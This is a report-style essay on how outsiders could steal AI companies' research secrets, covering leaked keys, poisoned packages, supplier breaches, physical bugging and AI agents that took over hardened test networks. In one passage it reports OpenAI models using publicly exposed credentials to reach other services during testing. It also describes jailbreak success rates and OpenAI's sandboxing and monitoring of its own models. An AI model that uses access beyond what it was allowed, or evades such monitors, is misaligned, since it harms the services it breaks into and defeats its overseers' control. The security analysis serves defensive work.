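Wiz looked in places that simpler scans tend to miss, including deleted copies of projects and employees' personal accounts. A company can check its own public code regularly and still miss a key that an engineer once saved in a hobby project. Deleting the key from the latest version of the code doesn't help, because GitHub keeps earlier versions. The only safe response is to cancel the key and issue a new one.

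The figure covers all kinds of credentials. Most would probably not have led to research, but some could have. One company had exposed a key that could open around 1,000 private models. Leaked keys for Weights & Biases, a service that AI developers use to record their experiments, exposed training data. Experiment records are close to an ideal target for someone seeking algorithmic secrets, because they show which settings the researchers tried and how well each one worked.

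Wiz found that almost half of its warnings either never reached the company or got no reply, so some of these keys may have stayed usable for a long time. It didn't report that criminals had used them. AI agents can exploit such mistakes too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models had used publicly exposed credentials on other services in a "small number of cases", according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

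Companies can also publish the code itself by mistake. In spring 2026 Anthropic released a version of its coding tool, Claude Code, with a file that let anyone reconstruct its source code. Digital Applied, a consultancy, counts 512,000 lines of exposed code, including code for 44 unreleased features. People copied the code across GitHub within hours, so Anthropic could not take it back.

The code controls how the model uses tools, asks for permission and works through a task. It is not a training recipe, but good design here can make the same model more useful, so parts of the code could count as algorithmic secrets under RAND's definition, which includes an idea's implementation. Nobody had to break in to get it, and it is therefore one of the clearest known cases of outsiders getting an AI company's design know-how.

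### Poisoned packages

In a supply chain attack, the intruder corrupts something the target already trusts. Open-source packages are good targets for this because one package often depends on dozens of others, and developers may not know all their names. The 2022 PyTorch attack used one such dependency.

An attack of this kind reached OpenAI in May 2026. Intruders had corrupted packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for building web applications, and the malicious code ran on two OpenAI employees' devices. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by The Hacker News, the malware targeted credentials in "a limited subset" of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open. OpenAI said that the intruders took a small amount of credential material but no other code or information.

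If that is right, the intruders had access to internal code but took none of it. Their program was probably built to collect passwords from as many victims as possible, and it had no way of identifying a valuable training method. An intruder who had specifically targeted OpenAI might have copied the code first. The stolen credentials could also have let someone return later, so it mattered that OpenAI quickly isolated the affected devices and accounts.

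Another package, codexui-android, was an original tool that worked as advertised. It let programmers use Codex remotely and had more than 29,000 downloads a week. Researchers at Aikido Security found that for about a month it had also been sending users' Codex login tokens to a server the attacker controlled. The attacker had put the malicious code only in the finished package, so a programmer who checked the source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

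### Breached suppliers

Mercor, the training-data supplier that intruders reached through LiteLLM, is the most worrying breached supplier because its customers' orders may reveal how those companies plan to train and grade their next models. There is no public evidence that the stolen files included a customer's training method, but they are more likely to contain one than files from any other known supplier breach.

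The Salesloft thefts of 2025 affected far more companies but were probably less relevant to research. The thieves mainly used the stolen tokens to copy sales and customer records. Google's threat analysts found that the thieves then searched those records for passwords and keys to other systems, since customers often paste these into support requests. No AI company is known to have lost research secrets this way.

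Information from one breach can also help outsiders carry out another. In 2026 unauthorised users got access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they got in through a third party and were helped by information exposed in a data breach. Using the model might let them learn something about its design, but that is very different from having its weights or training code.

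| Case | Way in | What outsiders reached | Did they get research secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft's customers, 2025 | Tokens stolen from a supplier | Mostly sales and customer records | None known |
| Mercor, 2026 | Corrupted open-source package | Source code and Slack data, according to the attackers | Possibly, through customers' orders |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Anthropic's own publishing mistake | 512,000 lines of code | Some design know-how, but no known training methods |
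| OpenAI, May 2026 | Corrupted open-source packages | Credentials from some internal repositories | No, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Flaws in forum software and the login system | An internal code repository | Unclear what it held |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Flaws in business software | Slack messages, meeting transcripts and personnel details | Unclear what the messages contained |

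None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a training method. But the victims wrote most of the public statements, and often had to judge from incomplete logs what an intruder had read.

### Patching

Installing fixes quickly gives intruders fewer ways in, and it has become more urgent. The Deep View, a newsletter, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found attackers now exploit 88 per cent of known flaws within two days of their publication. The figure presumably covers only flaws that are exploited, since most published flaws never are. Even so, a company that installs updates once a month would leave many of the dangerous ones unpatched for weeks.

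Patching would probably not have stopped either Hacktron or Cathedral, because both found flaws that the people responsible for the software fixed only afterwards. To defend against such flaws, a company has to find them first, pay others to report them, or limit what an attacker can reach through any one of them.

Temporary shields can provide some protection until a flaw is fixed. In November 2026 OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, an open-source tool that lets AI agents block the behaviour an exploit depends on while a Linux system keeps running. The Hacker News reports that it is meant to give defenders more time to test and install a proper fix. Someone still has to know about the flaw, however. A shield that blocks too much could also interrupt a training run, so researchers may be reluctant to let an agent install one without testing it first.

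### Separated networks and short-lived access

Separating networks makes it harder for an intruder to move from one system to another. If the sales software runs on a network with no connection to the research computers, someone who breaks into the sales software needs a separate way into the research computers. Anthropic says that Cathedral reached only a limited set of business systems, which suggests that something blocked it from going further, although Cathedral may have stopped by choice.

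Shared logins can undermine the separation between networks. The Hacktron team didn't need a network route from the help forum to OpenAI's code, because employees' accounts connected the two. Many companies let staff use one identity for everything, which is convenient and makes it easy to remove someone's access when they leave. But a flaw in the login system can then let an intruder get past the separation. A company can limit the damage by requiring a fresh phishing-resistant login for the most sensitive repositories, so that control of a ChatGPT or Codex account isn't enough to reach them.

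Companies can also slow intruders down by giving people powerful access only when they need it. Suppose an engineer uses a sensitive repository for two hours a week. If the engineer has permanent permission, a thief who takes over the account can open the repository at any time. If the permission lasts only for those two hours, a thief who tries at a random moment has about a 1 per cent chance of getting in.

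A thief can wait for the engineer's next session or request access in the engineer's name. Requiring a second person's approval makes the request harder to fake, if the approver checks why the engineer wants access. This works well for rare tasks, such as changing a security setting, but less well for daily research.

Short-lived credentials also make leaks less serious. A key that expires after an hour is useless by the time most thieves find it in public code or buy it on a forum. Malware that uses a key as soon as it finds one would still succeed.

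### Vetted and pinned packages

Pinning means setting a project to use one exact version of a package instead of automatically accepting newer ones. Vetting means checking that version before anyone can install it, often by keeping approved copies on the company's own server. Together they stop a corrupted update from reaching every laptop on the day it appears.

Waiting before installing new versions of software can help companies avoid malicious code. The malicious PyTorch dependency was available for about five days, so a one-week delay would have avoided it. A week would not have been enough for codexui-android, which stole tokens for about a month before researchers raised the alarm. But a team that had pinned an early version of that package would have been safe, because the attacker seems to have added the malicious code later.

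A company that waits a week to install every update also waits a week for security fixes, while attackers may need only two days to exploit a flaw. The sensible compromise is to install urgent fixes quickly and let other updates wait. But the company then has to judge which fixes are urgent, and an attacker can label a malicious release as an urgent fix.

Vetting also has to cover what people actually install, since a check of the public source code would have missed codexui-android. It helps to download models and datasets onto an isolated machine first. At a company where hundreds of researchers try new tools every week, a central team can't examine everything by hand, so most checks have to be automatic.

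### Blocking outgoing connections

An intruder who finds a secret still has to get the data out of the company's network. Most company networks block unknown incoming connections but let programs inside connect to almost any address on the internet. A stricter policy blocks outgoing connections by default and allows only those to addresses on an approved list. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted such a policy, requiring explicit approval for external connections. OpenAI had already described, in 2024, a similar rule for its research infrastructure.

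Blocking outbound connections can keep a secret of any size from leaving if it closes the only route to the thief's server. A limit on how much data can leave protects weights but lets a 15-kilobyte recipe through immediately. Blocking also hampers malware that has to contact its owner for instructions, so it can interrupt an intrusion well before the theft.

The TanStack incident suggests that OpenAI's version of the policy has limits. About ten months after the newspaper's report, malware on two staff devices sent out some credentials. Either the policy didn't fully cover those devices or the malware used a connection the policy allowed. Staff laptops are harder to restrict than research servers because people need the web for work and also use their computers at home.

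Intruders can also hide in permitted traffic. The Hacker News reports that the group Microsoft investigated in 2025 passed its commands through OpenAI's service for software developers. To a network filter, this would look like a connection to a reputable AI company. An AI developer can hardly block such connections, since its programs contact AI services all day. A filter could allow only the developer's own accounts on such a service, but it would have to inspect the traffic and not just the address.

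Data can also leak through a channel that a block on outgoing connections misses. The security company Check Point found that a malicious prompt could send private conversations out of ChatGPT through a side channel in the system that ran ChatGPT's code, even though OpenAI had tried to prevent direct outgoing connections. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, and there is no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

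The policy also doesn't help when the company itself delivers the data. Codex is meant to show employees code wherever they log in. When the Hacktron team took over employees' accounts, it could presumably view the repository through Codex, which OpenAI had deliberately put on the internet.

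## How much cheaper do AI agents make a break-in?

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that an AI model had taken over a well-protected simulated company network without human help. The median cost was $168, about a sixth of the budget RAND assumes for a lone amateur at OC1, the lowest grade on its scale of attackers.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

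In April 2026 AISI was using an easier simulation called The Last Ones, which models a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

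The newer test, Zero Energy, is much harder. It has stronger security, and nobody deliberately left a way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for office work, network management and research. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators and encrypted or signed internal traffic (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

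AISI told the models to take control of the research area, where a real company would probably keep many of its algorithmic secrets, and gave them no further guidance.

| Model | Network | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
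| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but that doesn't prove it always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do as well about one time in 20.

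The models also formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen models work this way in its earlier simulations.

### Conditions of the test

AISI turned off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect how the models behave for the public, who use them with those safeguards on.

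During the attacks, security software ran on individual machines, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or cut off the intruder. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection, which didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines had none of the fixes released since September 2026.

A router setup error gave the models a better start than AISI intended by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network. Without the error, the attack might have cost more or failed more often. But real networks contain such errors too, and this one remained through five months of work by specialists.

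A real company might be easier to attack in other ways. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old servers. It also lacked the cloud services most companies rely on, so the result doesn't translate directly into a success rate against an AI company. AISI adds that a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the agent could improve the results.

A second evaluation was less alarming. Irregular, an AI security company, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack any "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets had fewer gaps than AISI's network. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, so a company can't assume that its own network is as secure as those targets.

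### Where RAND's scale no longer fits

An attacker at OC1 has limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. That budget would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra against a network like Zero Energy, and an OC2 budget of $10,000 would pay for 59.

The grades still measure capability, since an operation as capable as ten experienced professionals is OC3 even if one person runs it with AI agents. But RAND also used the grades to indicate who could mount such an operation and how much it would cost, and those assumptions no longer hold for some kinds of hacking.

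The first is about skill. Each grade is based on people who know how to do the work, but someone who can describe a goal to an agent may not need to understand the attack. Agents could also help amateurs get zero-days, which are far too expensive for them to buy. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", its highest rating for dangerous hacking ability. According to OpenAI, a model can earn that rating either by finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-protected real systems or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. The rating alone therefore doesn't show that an amateur can now get zero-days for the price of a subscription.

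Agents also make labour cheaper. Ten professionals working full time for four months, which would fit RAND's description of OC3, would work about 6,900 hours. About 450 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would total the same number of hours and cost roughly $76,000, less than 8 per cent of an OC3 budget. An hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a professional's, but the attacker can run many copies at once and doesn't have to recruit anyone.

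Agents also make a break-in quicker. The median run took less than a day, whereas RAND assumes OC3 attackers have several months. A company that reviews its security alerts once a week could therefore lose a secret between reviews.

Agents may also be better at finding algorithmic secrets, because a language model, unlike ordinary password-stealing malware, can read thousands of documents and pick out the ones that seem valuable to a rival. AISI's test ended when the model gained control, so it didn't measure this.

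### What still limits the attacker

An agent can't plug in a device, photograph a whiteboard or chat to a researcher at a conference dinner. RAND's estimates for routes that need someone there in person are therefore less likely to be out of date than its estimates for hacking. But AI can still help with deception from a distance. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, warns that it helps attackers produce convincing fraudulent messages and fake video or audio.

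Staying hidden from live defenders is also still difficult. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52 per cent for evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent, although Astra did better at finding and exploiting flaws. Attackers are working on evasion, though. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which someone used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products.

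This protects better against an intruder who wants to read every new technique for a year, and so has to stay hidden that long, than against one who only has to find a single recipe and send it out before anyone reacts. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity, for example, but the agents may have reached Slack messages by then.

Attackers also need access to a capable model. OpenAI reports that, in tests with prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, ten attempts would give nearly a 60 per cent chance of at least one success. But a break-in takes many such requests, and OpenAI is stricter with accounts it considers risky, so an attacker might lose the account before getting far.

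Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid that problem because the developer can't monitor them or withdraw access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best ones trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months in 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will reproduce the largest recent jumps in ability.

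Open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that an attack run of a fixed length cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro was clearly weaker at long attacks.

### What AI and people did in the 2026 break-ins

The Hacktron researchers used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI's systems, and Cathedral used AI agents against Anthropic. AI probably made both attacks faster, but neither team has published a comparison with the same people working without AI, so it is unclear how much time it saved. It is also unknown how much the AI and the people's time cost.

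People chose the targets and decided what counted as success. Public accounts give little detail about who did what in between. Both teams were made up of security specialists, who know which leads are worth following, so these cases don't show that an amateur could have done the same.

There is better evidence about amateurs outside the AI industry. GAO describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices with weak passwords and no second login check. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) reports that attackers moved during the year from asking chatbots for advice to letting agents carry out several stages of an attack.

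OpenAI's models also broke into company systems during tests in 2026. Such cases involved four developers, and in most of them the models used basic methods such as using exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

### OpenAI's plan for its research environment

After that incident, OpenAI announced it would remove outgoing network access from its research computers, except to a short list of approved destinations. It is also closing indirect routes, such as shared services and private links to other systems. Programs that OpenAI considers risky or untrusted can't connect to the internet at all. When the work requires it, they can use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages.

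OpenAI also requires untrusted code written by its models to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the code away from the real one. Two independent sets of network controls surround the virtual machine, so a single flaw shouldn't let the code out. The company is isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services that the code could use to get around these controls.

Other measures are meant to find weaknesses and intruders sooner. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research systems regularly, and it plans to make this testing continuous. Staff will be able to stop a whole class of tests at once. The company is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when someone touches them, and putting sensors on individual machines. Automatic monitors check the reasoning and actions of models, including the coding agents that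 employees use, for signs of data theft, so they might catch an agent that is following instructions planted by an outsider.

OpenAI designed the plan mainly to contain its own models, but much of it would also hinder an outside thief. An intruder who took over a research computer would have few ways to send anything out. A planned alarm for unusual volumes of data would be more useful for protecting model weights than for protecting recipes.

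The plan offers less protection for secrets outside the research computers, such as those in chat, on laptops or in code that employees can open through their online accounts. OpenAI described several of the measures as still in progress, so the announcement isn't evidence that all of them work.

### How defenders use the same tools

A company can use the same kind of agent to test its own systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models to look for wrong settings in a test copy of its research platform. They found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A company could run an attack like the one on Zero Energy against itself every week for about $8,700 a year, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

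Fixing what the agents find takes longer, because someone has to change a system that other people are using. Martin reports that software makers issued fixes at record rates in the summer of 2026. The companies that run the software then have to install each fix. After the Zero Energy result, the British agency advised exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours, according to the summary in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

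A company that has only hours to install a fix has little time to test it. A faulty fix can take down the system it was meant to protect or interrupt a training run that has been going for weeks. Each published fix also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, and AI agents can study the fix as soon as it appears. Companies that install fixes late may therefore be worse off when software makers release more of them.

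Machine-checked proofs could rule out some flaws without anyone having to search for them. A programmer or an AI model writes a mathematical argument that a program has a certain property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, and a separate program checks each step. Writing such a proof for a large program has traditionally taken experts years, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require proofs only at the highest levels, for encryption software at ISL4 and for the basic systems software that handles secrets at ISL5. AI models can now write much of a proof, so companies may be able to afford them earlier.

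A proof covers only the property someone chose to prove, and it depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. It wouldn't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen session token or persuades the help desk to reset a password. A proof about the software in Zero Energy's router might not have ruled out the wrong setting that helped the models.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

For now, attackers probably gain more from AI than defenders do. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can accept some failed attempts by an agent, but a defender who lets an agent change settings on a live network risks stopping everyone's work.

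Martin wrote in September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in fixes. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and blamed the rise on cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial models. So far, AI seems to have mostly hurt companies that neglected basic security, and an AI company that has done the basics well may have seen little change.

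Defenders have some advantages that could matter more later. They can read their own source code, and they can often use the best closed models months before an equally good open model exists. They can also test the same system repeatedly. If a system has 20 flaws and each test has a 90 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, a single test has only a 12 per cent chance of finding all 20. Two independent tests together have an 82 per cent chance, and three have a 98 per cent chance. In practice the same model may keep missing the same flaw, so a company would do better to use several different models.

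This favours defenders most in software that changes slowly, such as encryption code or an operating system. Research code changes every week, and new experiments can add flaws as fast as agents remove them. Attackers may therefore keep their advantage in research environments for years after losing it elsewhere. The next year or so looks especially risky, because open models may catch up with GPT-6.2 Astra before most companies have finished rebuilding their networks. Later security improvements won't recover a training method stolen in that period.

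## What can someone in the office see, hear or take?

Anyone who wants to photograph a whiteboard or hide a microphone under a table has to get a person into or near the building. Many people with no role in research enter company offices every week, and most of them could see something useful without breaking anything.

### Who gets in, and what they can reach

These people differ mainly in how long they are alone and how strange it would look if they stopped to read something.

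| Person | Typical access | What they could most easily obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors, such as customers and job candidates | Meeting rooms in working hours, usually with a host | Whiteboards from the previous meeting, screens on the way past, talk in corridors |
| Cleaners | Whole floors, often alone and after hours | Notebooks, printouts, whiteboards and the contents of bins |
| Maintenance workers | Ceilings, cable cupboards and meeting-room equipment | Few documents, but the best places to hide a recorder |
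| Delivery workers | Reception or the post room, for a few minutes | A glimpse of screens and a chance to leave something behind |
| Other tenants | Shared lobbies and lifts, and rooms next door or opposite | Overheard talk and a view through glass |
| Impostors | Whatever the role they are playing would allow | The same as the real cleaner or visitor |
| Burglars | The whole office, for a short time | Laptops, drives and papers, though the company will probably notice |

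A whiteboard is probably the best target for someone with only a few seconds. Researchers use whiteboards to explain methods to each other, so a board often shows just the main idea, and one phone photo captures it all. A screen may show more detail, but the intruder has to pass while that detail is on display.

Conversation is slower to collect but often more complete. At about 150 words a minute, an hour's meeting produces 9,000 words, or roughly 53 kilobytes of text. A company fails Dean's test if a thief gets more than one of the month's ten most important kilobytes, so a recorder in the right meeting room could make it fail in an afternoon.

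A passer-by can read whatever the owner can on a laptop left unattended and unlocked, but can get little from one that is locked and has an encrypted disk. Intruders can also leave equipment behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe attackers who scatter USB sticks around a building, sometimes with the company's logo on them, and wait for an employee to plug one in.

An intruder doesn't need to understand the research to do any of this. A bribed cleaner can photograph every whiteboard on the floor and let someone else decide which ones matter. Recordings used to be harder to exploit because someone had to listen to them. A 32-gigabyte memory card holds around 4,400 hours of speech at modest quality, and software can now transcribe it all and search the text for the few minutes a rival would pay for.

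### How often does looking around work?

The most quoted evidence comes from experiments by the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm. 3M's *New Study Exposes Visual Hacking Is A Global Problem* describes 157 trials at 46 companies in eight countries. In each trial, a researcher posing as a temporary worker walked around looking for information, put a stack of papers marked confidential into a briefcase, and photographed a computer screen with a phone, all in full view of the staff.

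The researcher obtained information in 91 per cent of the trials, and got the first piece in less than 15 minutes in 49 per cent. In 68 per cent, no employee intervened. People reported the researcher to a supervisor only three times.

3M, which paid for the experiments, sells filters that stop people from reading a screen from the side, and its infographic (3M, 2016) uses the results to advertise them. That is a reason to check the experiments' design. The Ponemon Institute's *3M Visual Hacking Experiment* (2015) publishes the details of the American trials, which were 43 of the 157.

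A manager at each office knew about the test and gave the researcher a temporary badge, a desk and internet access. In most cases the manager also introduced the researcher to nearby staff as a temporary worker. The trials therefore measured what someone can collect once the company has let them in. They didn't test whether a stranger could get past reception, so they are better evidence about cleaners and contractors than about burglars.

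The experiment also counted an attempt as successful if it captured even one piece of information of any kind, most commonly a contact list or staff directory. Of the 168 items captured in the United States, the Ponemon Institute classed 34 as sensitive. About half of those were login details, which could still be serious at an AI company because they might give access to the systems that hold its research.

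It is uncertain how far the results apply to a research laboratory. The institute invited more than 100 American companies, but only eight took part, and only one of the 43 trials took place in a research and development department. The institute reports an average of 3.4 types of information per trial for such departments, which is impossible because a single trial would give a whole number.

The researcher got nothing in five American trials, including all three that the institute ran at a defence and aerospace company. An office whose staff are used to secrecy can apparently defeat this kind of intruder, even one with a valid badge. But three trials are weak evidence, and the other two failures were at an education and research organisation, which one might expect to be more relaxed.

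The institute also compared the 20 American trials in which the researcher captured least with the 23 in which the researcher captured most.

| Practice at the office | Trials with three or fewer types of information captured | Trials with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory training | 75% | 65% |
| Clean-desk policy | 70% | 57% |
| Standard shredding process | 60% | 48% |
| Process for reporting suspicious behaviour | 55% | 39% |
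| Privacy filters on screens | 50% | 43% |

All five practices were more common in trials where the researcher did badly. The gap was widest for reporting and narrowest for privacy filters, the sponsor's own product. Even the widest gap, 11 of 20 trials against 9 of 23, could easily be chance.

The difference between office layouts was larger. Across all the countries, the researcher captured an average of 4.5 pieces of information in open-plan offices and 3.2 in offices with separate rooms or high partitions. Having fewer walls plausibly lets people see more, though open-plan offices may differ in other ways too.

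### Devices that keep listening

A visitor can only take what is there during the visit, while a hidden device can stay in place until an important meeting. The best-documented cases of hidden devices involve states spying on other governments.

In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden plaque of the Great Seal of the United States. It contained a listening device that worked only when someone outside directed a radio signal at it. A search for suspicious transmissions would have missed the device whenever that signal was off, which helps to explain why American intelligence didn't discover it until 1952.

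The plaque got in as a gift, but listening devices can also be planted during renovations. In 2004 Australian intelligence officers got into government offices in Dili, the capital of East Timor, by posing as aid workers renovating them. They bugged the cabinet room while the two countries were negotiating a treaty over oil worth billions of dollars. A building contractor has a good reason to open walls and ceilings, and the occupants usually welcome the work.

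Criminals have used similar disguises. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, attackers posing as janitors installed keyloggers, which record everything someone types, including passwords. An attacker who gets into an office for one evening can therefore gain months of remote access.

Attackers can sometimes spy through microphones and cameras that the company itself installed. In March 2021 attackers broke into the systems of Verkada, a maker of internet-connected security cameras. Verkada said they had accessed video from some of its customers, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the number of accessible cameras in the hundreds of thousands. Both could be true if the attackers could open many more feeds than they watched. In 2018 researchers found flaws in a widely used brand of control panel for hotels and conference rooms that could have let an attacker secretly monitor a room, but they reported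 no known spying.

A security camera pointed at a research area may identify the person who plants a bug, but it also films the whiteboard. Anyone who breaks into the camera system can then read the board without entering the building.

### What has happened at AI companies' offices

No public account describes an outsider stealing secrets from inside an AI company's office. The nearest case involves an employee. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. No court has convicted him.

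According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, about two days after someone installed it. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. The room had no security camera then, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September. Alfozan did not have permission to use it. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI then added a camera, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. Staff later opened an unattended bag and found a similar recorder with Alfozan's wallet and identification.

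OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it had evidence of plans to place more. It also said it had seen no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The statement does not cover conversations in the room, which is where any algorithmic secrets would have been.

The recorder's purpose is still disputed. Prosecutors pointed to frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The defence argued in November that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the investigation wasn't finished. A judge allowed the defendant's release on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*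 (2026). In December, prosecutors asked for the defendant to be returned to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

An employee who plants a recorder is an insider, so this case isn't an outsider route. But a determined outsider could have managed most of what the alleged method required. Executives also used the room for briefings with government officials and business partners, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). Outsiders were therefore routinely within a few steps of the television, and any of them left alone for a minute could have reached behind it.

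The complaint also says the engineer used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. An intruder with a stolen login could get the same information from abroad and tell someone in San Francisco which room to visit and when.

AI companies have reasons besides theft to pay for guards and entry checks, some of which would also stop a thief. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says a man tried to set fire to business premises in San Francisco in April 2026, after throwing a petrol bomb at a home. In November, police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public, according to Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026). Neither case is known to involve stolen secrets.

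The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. A photograph of a whiteboard leaves no log, and a company can keep quiet about a recorder it finds. The security consultancy Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) that a security official at an unnamed AI laboratory was not worried about Chinese theft because no models resembling the laboratory's work had appeared in China. The account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the official overlooked that a careful thief would hide the theft.

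### Windows, homes and journeys

Someone outside the building may be able to see or hear what is happening inside. In 1980 American drug agents used a telescope to read the labels on containers in a flat across the street. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite a handheld directional microphone with an effective range of 150 metres. Several other companies probably have windows within that distance of a city-centre office.

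Blocking the direct view may not be enough. In 2014 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of ordinary objects, such as a crisp packet, which vibrate slightly when someone talks nearby. Other researchers have read the display of a phone they couldn't see by picking up the faint signals it sends to its screen. These were laboratory demonstrations, and a spy would usually have easier options, so they matter most for a company that has already blocked those.

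Staff also take research out of the office every evening. A thief can break into a home or take a laptop from a café table without having to get past a receptionist. Gladstone AI's investigators, who worked with the US State Department, said in 2024 that staff at leading laboratories were taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. They didn't name the laboratories, to protect their sources. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, and the State Department said the assessment did not necessarily represent the government's views. The finding is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence of what those companies allow today.

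Disk encryption, which RAND requires from ISL2, makes a stolen laptop much less useful if it was switched off or properly locked. It doesn't help against someone who snatches an unlocked one or reads the screen from the next table. Privacy filters make more sense in a café than in most offices, because strangers sit close by and nobody is likely to challenge them.

Travel gives states an advantage over other thieves. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, airport security checks often give governments a pretext for getting into travellers' devices, and capable intelligence services can reach a laptop in a hotel room while its owner is at dinner. A researcher whose laptop holds no secrets has much less to lose. RAND's ISL4 goes further, requiring approval for foreign travel and limiting remote work on secrets to a few approved, fixed locations, which would rule out the café.

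### Escorts, clean desks and covered windows

The cheapest defences are mostly changes in how employees behave. Hosts can stay with their visitors throughout the visit. If 30 people visit each day and each needs an hour's escort, that takes the equivalent of almost four full-time staff, but the hosts would spend most of that time with their guests anyway. Cleaners are harder to supervise because they work alone for hours. A company can move cleaning to the daytime, when researchers are around to notice someone photographing a desk, and ask research teams to empty their own bins.

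Badges help if staff look at them and know what they mean. The Ponemon researcher wore a genuine one, and most people let the researcher carry on. If temporary workers' badges were a different colour, employees would know who shouldn't be near the research desks, but they would still have to speak up. In the American trials, the researcher captured an average of 2.8 types of information when a worker spoke up and 4.3 when nobody did. Some of the difference may be because staff in alert offices also leave less information lying around.

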